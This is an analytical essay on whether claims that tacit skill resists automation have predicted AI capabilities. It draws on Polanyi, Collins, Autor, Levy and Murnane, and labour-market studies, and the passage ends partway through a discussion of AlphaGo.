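# How reliably claims about tacit skill have predicted what AI can do

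## What tacit skill is and what a claim about it predicts

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in doing something but cannot fully state in words or rules. Riding a bicycle and recognising a face are the standard examples. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Codified knowledge, by contrast, is knowledge that people can learn by reading rules, manuals or textbooks. Economists, philosophers and craftspeople have since used Polanyi's idea to argue that some work will be hard to automate. A claim of tacit skill is a prediction that a task will be hard for machines because the people who do it rely on tacit knowledge.

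### Polanyi's driver

Driving was one of Polanyi's examples. He wrote in 1966 that even thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. The labour economist David Autor opens *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) by quoting this remark.

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) imagines someone who has never seen a car learning a driving manual by heart. This person must first use the illustrations to find the parts of the car, then sit at the wheel and try out the instructions. Learning to drive begins only then, and as it goes on, the text moves to the back of the driver's mind and a skill takes its place. The manual helps, but someone has to connect its words with real pedals and a real road, and a second manual explaining how to do that would raise the same difficulty. Polanyi concluded that all knowledge is either tacit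 or rooted in tacit knowledge.

His cyclist shows the gap between telling and doing more sharply, because here the rule is known. To correct a tilt, a rider steers into a curve on the side of the tilt, and the radius *r* of that curve should follow

*r* ∼ *v*² / *α*

where *v* is the speed and *α* the angle of the tilt. At twice the speed the curve must be four times as wide; at twice the tilt, half as wide. The formula fits on one line and is no use to anyone learning to ride. Cyclists who have never heard of it keep their balance all the same.

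Polanyi explained this by the way attention works. A skilled person focuses on the whole performance and relies on the small movements that make it up without focusing on them. Pianists who start to concentrate on their fingers can become unable to keep playing. Polanyi also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when asked, they could not say which syllables they were. The psychologist Eriksen disputed the finding in 1956 but accepted it in 1960.

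Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that although skills can be taught, instruction always leaves a gap, which pupils close by their own effort. In closing it, he argued, they discover something the teacher could not put into words. His example was medicine, where textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to students until they have learnt to apply it at the bedside.

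### Three reasons why knowledge goes untold

Thornton points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that "cannot tell" is ambiguous. It might mean that people cannot put all they know into words at a particular moment, or that they never could. The difference matters a great deal for predicting what machines will do.

The sociologist Harry Collins has studied how scientists pass skills to one another since the 1970s, and he deals with the ambiguity by sorting tacit knowledge by what keeps it tacit. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he calls the shallowest sort relational. It goes untold only because the knower is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Much of the tacit knowledge he found among laser builders was relational. He visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, which was already working in laboratories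 in the United States. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had got something essential through personal contact. Relational knowledge can go into a manual as soon as somebody notices that it is missing.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the standard example is knowing how to ride a bicycle. Collins believes that people can in principle make this knowledge explicit too. People react too slowly to ride by following Polanyi's formula, but a robot might react fast enough.

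Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and individuals acquire it by living among its members. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, illustrate it by comparing a salute with a greeting. Anyone who repeats the movement of a salute has saluted, but a greeting has to change with the company and the occasion, and the same gesture in the wrong setting may come across as joking or hostile. Collins knows of no way to write such knowledge down. He qualifies this with "as far as we can foresee", meaning that small steps from present understanding will not produce a way, though some unexpected discovery might.

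Collins insists that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together in a craft. He objected when a reviewer offered the skill of a master craftsman as an example of relational knowledge. In his analysis of a master baker, machines can take over a great deal of the work, but judging how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge, because it depends on what a community of bread eaters will tolerate.

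Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, disputes Collins's account of the body, arguing that explicit rules can't capture bodily skill even in principle, however fast they are applied. A butcher's best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke. Cheng argues that no list of if-then rules can capture quantities that all depend on one another at every instant. This is a good objection to lists of rules but a weaker one to Collins's account, because the cycling formula also relates continuous quantities and is explicit.

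### From "cannot tell" to "cannot program"

The idea mattered for computers because, as Autor explains, a programmer used to have to understand the full sequence of steps in a task and write a program that reproduced them before a computer could do it. Programmers could do this for payroll, but not for cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl or naming a bird from a glimpse, because people do these things without knowing what steps they take. Autor named this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. It underlies economists' distinction between routine tasks, which programmers can spell out as rules, and non-routine ones.

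Collins (2024) recalls in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that during the "expert systems" boom of the 1980s and 1990s, researchers interviewed specialists and tried to turn what they said into code. The resulting programs failed tests designed to expose what the specialists had left unsaid, such as when it is legitimate to break a rule.

The obstacle was real, but predicting from it that machines will not do the task requires two further assumptions. The first is that nobody else can work out the rules that the practitioner is unable to state. The bicycle is a counterexample, because Polanyi could give the formula that riders cannot. The second is that a machine needs stated rules. In machine learning, a system instead adjusts itself to fit many recorded cases, with no rules from an expert. Autor was already describing this in 2014 as computer science's attempt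 to get around Polanyi's paradox.

Collins treats cycling as somewhat less tacit once a robot might do it by formula. Thornton objects that what a robot does changes nothing about how a human rider knows what to do. He thinks Collins has confused a person's knowledge of a task with the task itself. Whoever is right about the word "tacit", a robot that could cycle would not make a rider's knowledge any easier to put into words. People's inability to explain a skill is a fact about people, so using it to predict what machines can do requires a separate argument.

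Polanyi himself predicted little about what machines would be able to do. His 1966 essay rejects the assumption that mental processes consist of explicit performances which a computer could reproduce, but it does so to dispute the claim that machines could think and feel. He says that people would rightly refuse to credit a machine with thought however perfectly it copied the outward actions, so a car that drove itself faultlessly would not refute his position.

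### Turning "never" into a forecast

The popular form of the claim is much bolder. The Star Tribune's *Labor v. Machine, and Labor is Hanging in There* (August 2014) called Polanyi's idea the main support for the view that machines "will never successfully replace human labor". The economist Michael Piore, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, likewise takes Autor to hold that machines would never completely substitute for the human capacity to generate tacit knowledge. Autor himself wrote that many familiar tasks "cannot currently be computerized". Collins says his book on the subject contains no prophecy. Collins and Thorne call themselves "analysts not prophets" and say that critics had declared most of AI's startling breakthroughs impossible. It would be unfair to fault any of these scholars for the stronger claims other people made.

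Some critics did say that computers would never do a particular task. Collins writes that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus became notorious for wrongly predicting that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster at chess. Collins partly defends him, because Dreyfus reasoned from what people then knew, and everyone was surprised that computers had to calculate only a little further ahead to win. Unlike the newspaper's sentence, Dreyfus's prediction named a task and a standard of performance, so nobody can dispute that it failed. But like any prediction that something will never happen, it had no date at which anyone could have declared it right.

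A claim that others can score needs four parts: a task, a standard of performance, a date and a probability. The standard causes the most trouble, and the story of the home bread-making machine shows why. The management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi made the story well known, and Gourlay retells it. The first prototype made poor bread, and a master baker was unable to explain to its developers what was missing. One of them then trained under the baker and saw that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it, which turned out to be the secret. Nonaka and Takeuchi concluded that the baker's tacit knowledge had gone into the machine and its manual.

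Ribeiro and Collins (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested that conclusion by making bread with and without one of the machines and comparing the actions involved. They found that the machine copies the mechanical side of only a few of the baker's actions. It works because the people around it supply the rest, in a kitchen they have rearranged to suit it. The machine can make bread with that help, but it can't do everything the baker does. People who had made opposite predictions about whether it could make bread could therefore both claim to be right, unless they had agreed beforehand how much help it was allowed.

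A baker might well say, "No machine will ever replace a master baker." This claim combines three questions: whether a system can do a task to a stated standard (capability), whether people use it for the task in practice (deployment), and how many people still earn their living from the work (employment). The table restates the claim as a forecast for each. The probabilities are invented to illustrate what a confident sceptic might say at the end of 2026.

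| Question | What would have to happen by 31 December 2031 | Sceptic's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A machine makes sourdough from ordinary flour with nobody touching the dough, and in 100 blind comparisons professional bakers prefer its loaf to a master baker's at least 50 times | 10% |
| Deployment | At least half the sourdough that independent bakeries in Britain sell comes from dough that no person has shaped | 5% |
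| Employment | The official count of people working as bakers in Britain is at least a fifth lower than in 2026 | 10% |

Suppose a machine wins the tasting in 2029, but it costs more than a small bakery earns in a year, and customers like to see a baker at work. The sceptic's forecast about capability would be wrong, but the forecasts about deployment and employment would be right. If the sceptic had predicted only that machines would not "replace" bakers, both the sceptic and the engineer who built the machine would claim to have been right.

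Bakers may also lose their jobs even though no machine comes near the standard, because shoppers switch to a cheaper factory loaf that the tasting panel would have rejected, or eat less bread. And wide deployment of a machine that does meet the standard may not reduce the number of bakers if it makes good bread cheap enough for many more shops to open. The number of employed bakers is therefore poor evidence of whether a machine has acquired the skill.

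Even the capability forecast leaves out the judgement of which loaf is good, which on Collins's account is the collective part of the baker's knowledge. The panel makes that judgement, so a machine could win the tasting without being able to tell a loaf fit to sell from one that should be thrown away. Anyone who thinks this judgement is the real skill should add it to the task by requiring the machine to reject its own failures and to agree with the bakers about which loaves are failures.

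The prediction includes a probability because few people who know a craft are certain about its future, and because a single outcome is weak evidence about whether a forecast of 10 per cent was right. Many forecasts together can be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10 per cent chance will happen. "Never", taken literally, is a probability of zero, so one exception shows that it was too low.

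## The case that tacit skill is a lasting barrier to automation

Some economists argue that computers take over the tasks people can spell out and leave people the rest. Some sociologists of knowledge argue that the instructions for certain actions could never be complete, because a community keeps changing what counts as doing them properly. Few in either group say that machines will never do a particular job, but both groups expect tacit skills to be automated slowly, if at all.

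### The task model

Economists had found that industries which adopted computers also employed more graduates, but had not explained why. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, looked for the cause in what computers do. They began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following holes punched in cards. They argued that modern computers still work this way, following stored instructions quickly and accurately, and that these instructions must specify in advance what the machine does in every contingency.

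This is why their line between routine and non-routine tasks depends only on whether people understand the rules well enough to write them in code, not on whether the work is dull. Driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque both count as non-routine, although most adults manage them without much trouble.

The model also separates manual work from work with information, which gives four kinds of task and a prediction for each. Autor and colleagues predicted that computers would largely replace people in routine work of both kinds, such as calculation, record-keeping and repetitive assembly. They classed medical diagnosis and legal writing, along with selling and managing staff, as non-routine work with information. They predicted "strong complementarities" for this work, meaning that computers would make doctors and lawyers more productive. They classed truck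 driving, like cleaning, as non-routine manual work, and predicted that computers would do little to replace drivers or help them.

A single equation holds the economics:

*Q* = (*R* + *C*)¹⁻ᵝ × *N*ᵝ

Here *Q* is output, *R* is routine labour, *C* is computer capital, *N* is non-routine labour, and *β*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much non-routine work matters. A computer can fully replace a clerk because *R* and *C* are added together. Their sum is multiplied by *N*, so more routine input, whether from people or computers, makes non-routine work more valuable.

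Suppose *β* is ½ and there are 100 units of each kind of input, so output is also 100. Computers become cheap, and firms buy enough of them to raise routine input to 400, which doubles output to 200. An extra unit of non-routine work now adds 1 unit of output instead of ½, and an extra unit of routine work adds only ¼. The clerk's wage falls with the price of computing, while the lawyer's rises, and clerks who can do non-routine work have a reason to switch. Autor and colleagues did not apply the equation to truck driving and similar work because they expected computers to have little effect on it.

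They tested the model on American data for 1960 to 1998, using a government dictionary that rates the tasks in each occupation. They set the average for every type of task at the 50th percentile in 1960 and measured later years against the 1960 ranking. By 1998 non-routine analytic work had risen to 58.7 and non-routine work with other people to 62.2, while routine work with information had fallen to 44.4. During the 1990s routine work with information fell most in the industries where computer use grew most, and their fitted line implies almost no fall in an industry where computer use did not grow. When they made the same comparison for the 1960s, before computers had spread through workplaces, they found no significant link. This makes it less likely that these industries had already been moving away from routine work with information before they adopted computers.

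A job may not be secure just because its tasks are hard to automate. Non-routine manual work fell furthest of all, to 41.3, and it was already falling in the 1960s. No computer of that time could drive a truck or clean an office, so something other than computers must have reduced the share of such work.

The definition is also a problem. If "non-routine" means that nobody can yet write down the rules, then computers cannot do non-routine work by following rules, by definition. The model doesn't cover machines that do the work in some other way. Autor and colleagues saw this, and wrote that non-routine tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization" and that the need for explicit instructions was a binding constraint "at present". Their footnotes mentioned two ways past this constraint. One was neural networks, which recognise patterns and were under development, but had so far played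 little part in the computer revolution. The other was a well-controlled setting, which could often make up for a machine's lack of flexibility, as the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had observed in 1960.

According to a third footnote, a machine can take over a job without doing everything the worker does. Cash machines, for example, had replaced much of the bank teller's work although they could not verify a signature or chat while counting out the money. But the table of predictions circulates without the cautions in these footnotes, and it gives no dates or standards of performance. A computer that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct would fit the prediction about legal writing. Contracts that need no correction would count against it, but the table doesn't specify how many it would take to show that the prediction had failed.

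### The left turn across traffic

Levy and Murnane, two of the three economists, took the argument to a wider audience in *The New Division of Labor* (2004), which opens with a failed forecast. In 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal warned President Johnson that computers would soon cause mass unemployment. According to Levy and Murnane, the committee assumed that machines able to process some kinds of information would soon process every kind. Computers already played chess well, so it was easy to suppose that they would soon be able to cross a crowded room and pick an apple from a bowl, as a four-year-old can. Forty years later, nobody had solved that problem.

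Levy and Murnane expected people to keep the advantage over computers in two kinds of work. One was "expert thinking", or solving new problems that have no routine solution. The other was "complex communication", such as persuading or explaining, where a person conveys both facts and a particular interpretation of them. They expected the boundary between people and computers to keep moving in the same direction, so that these two kinds of work would matter more and more.

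They also saw that the boundary could move without people noticing. In June 2003 a General Electric technician came to mend an ice-maker and apologised for having had to ring for directions. The work order had no street address because speech recognition software had booked the visit, and it was not yet good enough to understand an address. The technician blamed inexperienced staff at a new call centre in Costa Rica.

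Levy and Murnane used driving as their example of work well beyond the boundary. In a passage reprinted by WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?*, they describe a truck driver who constantly takes in information by sight, sound and touch. An engineer might start with a video camera and other sensors, but a left turn against oncoming traffic involves so many factors that they found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what the driver does. In the same year, the American defence research agency DARPA held a 150-mile race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best of them broke down or got stuck before the eighth mile. Six years later, Google announced that its cars had driven more than 1,000 miles on American roads with no human involvement.

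The left turn has since become a standard example of a failed prediction, partly through the book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee from which WBUR took the passage. They summarize Levy and Murnane as thinking that driving in traffic could not be automated. In the words they quote, Levy and Murnane were more careful, writing that putting such knowledge into software was "at present" enormously difficult, except in highly structured situations. A car that learned to turn left from recordings of other drivers would refute their conclusion that computers could not easily take over jobs like truck driving, but not the doubt behind it, that anyone would discover the rules. The conclusion follows from that doubt only if finding the rules is the only way to build the machine.

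### Autor's two ways round the barrier

Autor returned to the subject in 2014, using Polanyi's paradox to explain what the economists Maarten Goos and Alan Manning had named job polarization, in which employment was growing in high-paid and low-paid work and shrinking in between. Routine tasks are most common in middle-paid work such as bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production. Non-routine tasks are most common at the two ends, where managers and professionals need judgement and persuasion, and cleaners, cooks and home health aides have to adapt to each room or person. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 per cent of US employment in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012. The share of middle-wage jobs also fell in all 16 European countries for which Autor gives figures.

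Being hard to automate helps some workers more than others. Autor gives the example of a builder who can operate an excavator, whose judgement is worth more because he can do far more in a day than he could with a shovel. A builder who can use only a shovel loses out. Cleaners and kitchen staff gain less than the excavator operator because computers don't make them much more productive and many people can do their work without long training. People who lose mid-level jobs also compete for this work, which holds wages down. Tacit skill may therefore protect a job from automation without making it pay well if almost everyone has that skill.

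Autor then described two ways in which engineers deal with tasks whose rules nobody knows. The first, environmental control, means changing the setting of a task so that a machine can do it without human flexibility. Robots fit windshields in car factories, where every car arrives in the same position. Technicians replace broken windshields, because removing the glass and preparing the frame require constant adjustment. Cars also depend on environmental control. They can't drive on most natural ground, so people have levelled and paved an area of the United States about the size of Ohio.

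Autor's most detailed example is a warehouse system from Kiva, which Amazon bought in 2012. In an ordinary warehouse, human pickers ran between the shelves to find each item. In a Kiva warehouse, low robots slide under the shelves, lift them and carry them to a person at a packing station, where a laser pointer shows which item to take. The robots never touch the goods. Kiva rearranged the job so that people still do the difficult part, recognising and grasping thousands of different objects, but in only two places. The 2003 table listed "picking or sorting" as routine work that computers would largely replace, but in 2014 Autor wrote that no workable robot could match a human picker. "Picking" covers very different jobs, and whether one is routine depends a good deal on how tidy the surroundings are.

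Autor counted Google's car as environmental control too, because it compared what its sensors detected with maps on which people had marked every road, signal and sign in advance. If it met an unexpected detour, or a police officer directing traffic where the map showed a light, it asked the human operator to take over. Autor likened it to a train on invisible tracks. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, however, had written that Google's engineers took no shortcuts in meeting the challenges of driving. This disagreement affects how predictions should be scored. If Autor was right, the early Google car was no evidence that a machine had a driver's skill, however many miles it covered, but it might still have been able to do a driver's job wherever people had made the map.

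The other way around the barrier is machine learning, which Autor explained using the example of recognising chairs. A programmer might list a chair's features: legs, arms, a seat and a back. But many chairs have no arms, and some have no legs. If the programmer makes those features optional, the program starts to accept tables. Any schoolchild can recognise chairs better than this, though nobody can say exactly how. A learning system doesn't need the programmer's list because it learns from a large collection of pictures that people have labelled. It works out which visual attributes make the label "chair" more likely, and applies the result to new pictures.

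Autor reported that computer scientists disagreed about whether learning from examples would be enough. Some expected learning systems to match or exceed people as computing power and collections of examples grew. Others suspected that such systems would be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions. Autor explained this doubt using the example of a chair, which is a chair because somebody built it for people to sit on. A traffic cone looks a little like a chair, but anyone who thinks about the shape of the human body can see that it would make a poor seat. A system that had learnt only from appearances might never work this out, even from an unlimited supply of pictures. Autor found the products of the day sometimes uncannily accurate, usually only so-so, and occasionally unfathomable. For example, IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered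 a question about American cities with Toronto.

This is much more cautious than the position others have attributed to Autor. He thought the obstacles to automating flexibility, judgement and common sense "remain immense", but he also described the tool that might remove them, gave the case for and against it, and advised readers to treat its failures as those of a prototype.

His forecast about jobs does not depend on the barrier. In his conclusion he supposes that breakthroughs do come soon, and he still expects new work to make up for the old, as it did when farming fell from 41 per cent of American employment in 1900 to 2 per cent in 2000. He also expected many middling jobs, such as those of plumbers and medical technicians, to last because they mix routine and non-routine tasks that are hard to separate. As a counterexample, he describes a telephone adviser's job divided so that a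 computer finds the answer and a person who knows only what is on the screen reads it out politely, which gives the customer worse help. This argument is about how firms organise work, so it could be right even if a machine could do each task separately.

### Actions with no fixed form

The barrier economists describe exists because nobody has yet found the rules behind tacit skill. The one sociologists describe would remain even if engineers could record and copy every movement a worker makes, so there is a stronger case that it will last.

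In *The Shape of Actions*, Collins and Kusch (1999) divide intentional actions into two kinds. Mimeomorphic actions are ones people try to do the same way each time, such as a golf swing. Polimorphic actions are ones that members of a community expect to vary with the social context. The prefix is a pun on the Greek words for "many" and "city". Writing a love letter is polimorphic, because someone who sent the same letter to every recipient would not really have written one.

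Under this distinction, a machine could take over an action only if copying the visible behaviour would reproduce the action. That works for a golf swing but not for a love letter, because the right words depend on who is writing to whom and what has already passed between them. Machines can therefore mimic some mimeomorphic actions but not polimorphic ones. *Ways of going on*, which applies the scheme to medical practice, adds that some mimeomorphic actions are also beyond machines, simply because they are physically complicated. Better engineering could remove that difficulty, but it would not help with actions that people can master only by being brought up or trained within a community.

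Most skilled work mixes the two kinds. The software tester Michael Bolton, writing on his site DevelopSense, uses driving as an example. Changing gear is mimeomorphic, and most North American drivers have long left it to an automatic gearbox. Merging into traffic is polimorphic, as are turning left and knowing when to break the letter of a traffic law while keeping to its spirit. On this account, the left turn is hard because drivers negotiate it with one another by local custom, rather than because it involves so many factors, as Levy and Murnane thought. Collins contrasts Britain and North America, where drivers expect others to follow the rules and become furious when they don't, with China and India, where, he says, everyone expects the unexpected and nobody minds. A Chinese driver replied under Bolton's post that he was upset all the time. If Collins, a specialist in social conventions,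 misjudged these ones from outside, that supports the claim that people have to learn them from inside.

Collins has since partly conceded a weak point in this argument. He had reasoned that machines could not keep up with changing conventions because they do not live in society, but a system that learns from what people write can follow at least some of the changes. In 2024 he credited language models with "startling improvements in language handling" and with the potential to keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. He still objected that they have no moral compass and produce fabrications as fluently as facts.

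His later work with Thorne narrows the claim further. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises it as saying that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using judgement formed in conversation within small, closed groups of experts, and that language models currently have no access to those conversations. This covers much less than the whole of social life. It also makes the barrier depend on where conversations take place and whether anyone records them, both of which can change.

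### What went into the bread machine

The home bread-making machine developed by the Japanese company Matsushita shows what the sociologists' argument implies for a product. Nonaka and Takeuchi used its story to support a theory in which people pass on tacit knowledge through shared practice and then make it explicit, so that an organisation can build on it. If they were right, tacit skill is only a temporary obstacle, and a company that wants to automate a craft should send an engineer to apprentice in it.

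In *The bread-making machine*, Ribeiro and Collins attribute the machine's success to the people around it and call it a "social prosthesis". An artificial leg works without containing the skill of walking because the wearer adjusts to it and makes up for what it cannot do. The owner of a bread machine likewise makes up for what the machine lacks, whereas a master baker needs no such help.

Gourlay's *Conceptualizing knowledge creation* raises a more basic doubt about whether the twist of the dough mattered at all. Nonaka and Takeuchi describe the problem in one place as the bread's taste and in another as the machine's kneading. Gourlay points out that ingredients, the maturing of the dough and baking all affect taste, but kneading does not. If taste was the problem, the team may have solved it by accident during a long series of other changes and then credited the twist. People often misidentify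 the reasons for their success, and Gourlay notes that even scientists do.

He also thinks the designers had no need to capture the baker's skill. They wanted a machine that would sell and make bread that seemed to customers like a baker's, so they designed a new way of making bread that suited a machine. He borrows a comparison from the education researcher Carl Bereiter, who said that people learned to fly by turning flight into a different problem, not by imitating birds. Breadmaking had already begun to change in this way by the 1940s, when machines in Britain were kneading large batches of dough, though much of the rest of the process remained a craft.

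In both accounts, the machine makes bread without a baker's tacit knowledge, which is another example of environmental control. The sociologists can therefore be right about what machines lack, and a forecast based on their argument can still be wrong. Anyone predicting that a craft will resist automation would also have to show that nobody can rearrange the work, or that customers will refuse what the rearranged work produces. In his account of the baker, Collins writes a good deal about whether the work can be rearranged but almost nothing about whether customers would accept the result.

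### Experience as protection

In 2003, the distinction between safe and threatened work was between occupations, and doctors and lawyers were considered safe. That distinction became hard to defend once chatbots could draft legal documents and write computer code. The newer argument, which applies within professions, is that AI replaces codified knowledge, while the tacit knowledge that comes with experience still protects older workers.

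Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* argues that generative AI most easily replaces knowledge that people can write down, because it learns from documented data. On this view, AI could learn tacit knowledge only after someone had put it into words. The commentary's evidence is a review of 102 randomised trials of programmes to help people find work, such as training and wage subsidies. The results varied widely, and for training programmes, the recorded features of the programmes and their settings explained only about 30 per cent of the variation. The commentary suggests that much of the rest reflects the unwritten skill of the people who ran the programmes.

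That is possible, but the unexplained 70 per cent also contains measurement error and everything else the researchers did not record, as the commentary acknowledges. The commentary's central premise is also doubtful, because in Autor's example a computer learnt to recognise chairs from labelled pictures although nobody had put into words what makes a chair. Its warning about training is more convincing. If firms give beginners' practical work to AI, fewer people will gain the experience that AI supposedly cannot acquire.

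Two studies from 2025 gave this version of the argument its best-known evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the US, covering millions of American workers. The economists sorted occupations by how much of the work generative AI could affect and tracked employment by age group. After generative AI came into wide use, employment of early-career workers fell in the most exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones, which could happen even if few of these young people lost their jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. The economists suggested the difference between codified and tacit knowledge as a possible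 explanation.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum used résumés and job postings to study employment at American firms. They counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised for someone to integrate the technology into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at firms that had adopted it fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. Most of the fall came from slower hiring rather than dismissals or departures.

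Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic stopped doing so. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, and their result held when they left out technology firms and jobs that suit remote work. These checks help, but they would not account for a firm that responded to higher interest rates by cancelling graduate hiring in exposed office jobs while keeping everyone else.

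Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum face a different problem, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company that advertises for an AI specialist may already be planning to reorganise and employ fewer juniors. The timing is a slight problem too, because junior employment at the adopting firms began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which is very early for many of them to have rebuilt their work around it.

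A pause in hiring also reduces employment more among young workers than older ones, regardless of what either group knows. Imagine an occupation that everyone enters at 22 and nobody leaves, with equal numbers at each age. If firms hire nobody for one year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter because its oldest members turn 26 and no one replaces them, while the older group grows. Any cause of a hiring freeze in occupations exposed to AI would produce this pattern, whether or not AI could do what experienced workers do.

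Neither study measured tacit knowledge. One used age and the other used seniority, and both are associated with many other advantages. Experienced workers have contacts and the trust of clients, and they may cost more to dismiss. They also know things about their own firm, such as which system holds the correct figures, that are unwritten only because nobody has bothered to record them. In Collins's terms this knowledge is relational, and an AI system could use it once somebody wrote it down. A study of call-centre staff by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped novices most, apparently by passing on the habits of the best workers.

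To test the explanation directly, researchers would need to rate occupations, before looking at the employment figures, by how much of the skill can be learned from manuals and how much only through years of practice. They could then compare workers of the same age in occupations equally exposed to AI. If tacit knowledge is what protects workers, experience should protect them most in occupations learned mainly through practice.

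## The case that machines learn tacit skill from examples

A master baker can leave dough for the right amount of time without being able to explain how long to leave it, and somebody can record what the baker did. Machine learning uses records like these. If a machine can learn from what skilled people do, it may not matter much whether they can explain how they do it.

### Learning without the rule

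Engineers first collect records of many situations and what a skilled person did in each. They choose a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers, and give those numbers arbitrary starting values. A program uses the model to guess what the person did in each situation, measures how far off the guesses are, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this, often millions of times. Finally, the engineers test the model on cases left out of training, because it may have fitted quirks of the training cases without learning anything that applies to others.

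Training looks for the value of *w* that makes the average error, *E*, as small as possible:

*E*(*w*) = (1/*n*) × [*L*(*f*(*x*₁, *w*), *y*₁) + … + *L*(*f*(*x*ₙ, *w*), *y*ₙ)]

Here *n* is the number of examples. In the first example, *x*₁ is the situation and *y*₁ is what the skilled person did in it, and so on up to *x*ₙ and *y*ₙ. *w* is the set of the model's adjustable numbers, and *f*(*x*₁, *w*) is the model's prediction for the first situation. *L* measures the error in a prediction, for instance by squaring the difference between the prediction and what the person did.

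Suppose a baker lets dough rise longer when the kitchen is cold, but cannot say how much longer. On three mornings when the kitchen is 1, 2 and 3 degrees colder than usual, an apprentice records that the baker allows 12, 19 and 30 extra minutes. A model with one adjustable number, *w*, estimates the extra minutes as *w* times the number of degrees.

| *w* | Guesses (minutes) | Size of errors | Average squared error |
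|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, 10, 15 | 7, 9, 15 | 118.3 |
| 8 | 8, 16, 24 | 4, 3, 6 | 20.3 |
| 10 | 10, 20, 30 | 2, 1, 0 | 1.7 |
| 11 | 11, 22, 33 | 1, 3, 3 | 6.3 |

Training produces a value of 10 extra minutes per degree. On a fourth morning, the kitchen is 4 degrees colder and the baker allows 41 extra minutes. The model predicts 40, although this morning was not among its examples.

The formula has no term for the baker's reasons, so the error is the same whether or not the baker can state the rule.

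Learning from examples instead requires notes that include whatever the baker responds to. If the baker goes by the feel of the dough and the apprentice writes down only the temperature, more training will not recover the skill. Somebody also has to choose a measure of error that reflects good work, and the examples have to cover the conditions the machine will meet. If the heating fails and the kitchen is 15 degrees colder, the model will recommend an extra two and a half hours, when the baker would probably carry the dough to a warmer room. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of methods for copying experts, lists such gaps in the demonstrations as a difficulty for this kind of training. For many physical trades, hardly anyone has made suitable recordings.

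Nobody can read a skill off the millions or billions of adjustable numbers in a large model, but anyone who has the numbers can copy them. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, describe this as knowledge that is codifiable for machines but not for humans. A master baker can work in only one bakery at a time, whereas a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers allow. Ide and Talamàs also quote Autor, who by 2024 was writing that AI "gains mastery without explicit instruction", a much less guarded claim than his account of learning systems ten years earlier.

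Philosophers still disagree about whether to call this tacit knowledge. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Céline Budding argued in 2025 that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, although Davies denied that neural networks could. A forecast of whether a machine will make good bread does not depend on resolving this disagreement.

### Whose rules does the machine follow?

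The economist Daniel Susskind (2018) argued in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* that other economists had severely underestimated machines. Computers were taking over tasks that the 2003 task model had classed as non-routine, and he thought economists had misunderstood why.

Their explanation was that learning systems recover the hidden rules people follow. On this view, a program that predicts a judge's decisions has made the judge's unspoken procedure explicit, and the task was more routine than anyone had realised. Susskind argued that many systems instead find rules of their own, which need not resemble any person's. If so, people's inability to state their rules limits a machine only when it must do the task the way they do.

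Whether a machine recovers human rules or finds its own matters for forecasting. To recover human rules, it needs recordings of skilled people, and it will probably end up about as good as they are. A machine that finds its own rules could become better than any of them, and may not need the recordings if it has some other way to tell good results from bad.

Susskind's best evidence is AlphaGo, a system the company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), its training began with 28 million positions from 160,000 games between strong human players. Each example paired a board position with the expert's next move. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) reports that the resulting network predicted 55.7 per cent of human moves in games outside its training set. The human move was among its top five predictions almost 90 per cent of the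 time. DeepMind then improved the system by having it play against itself. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016.

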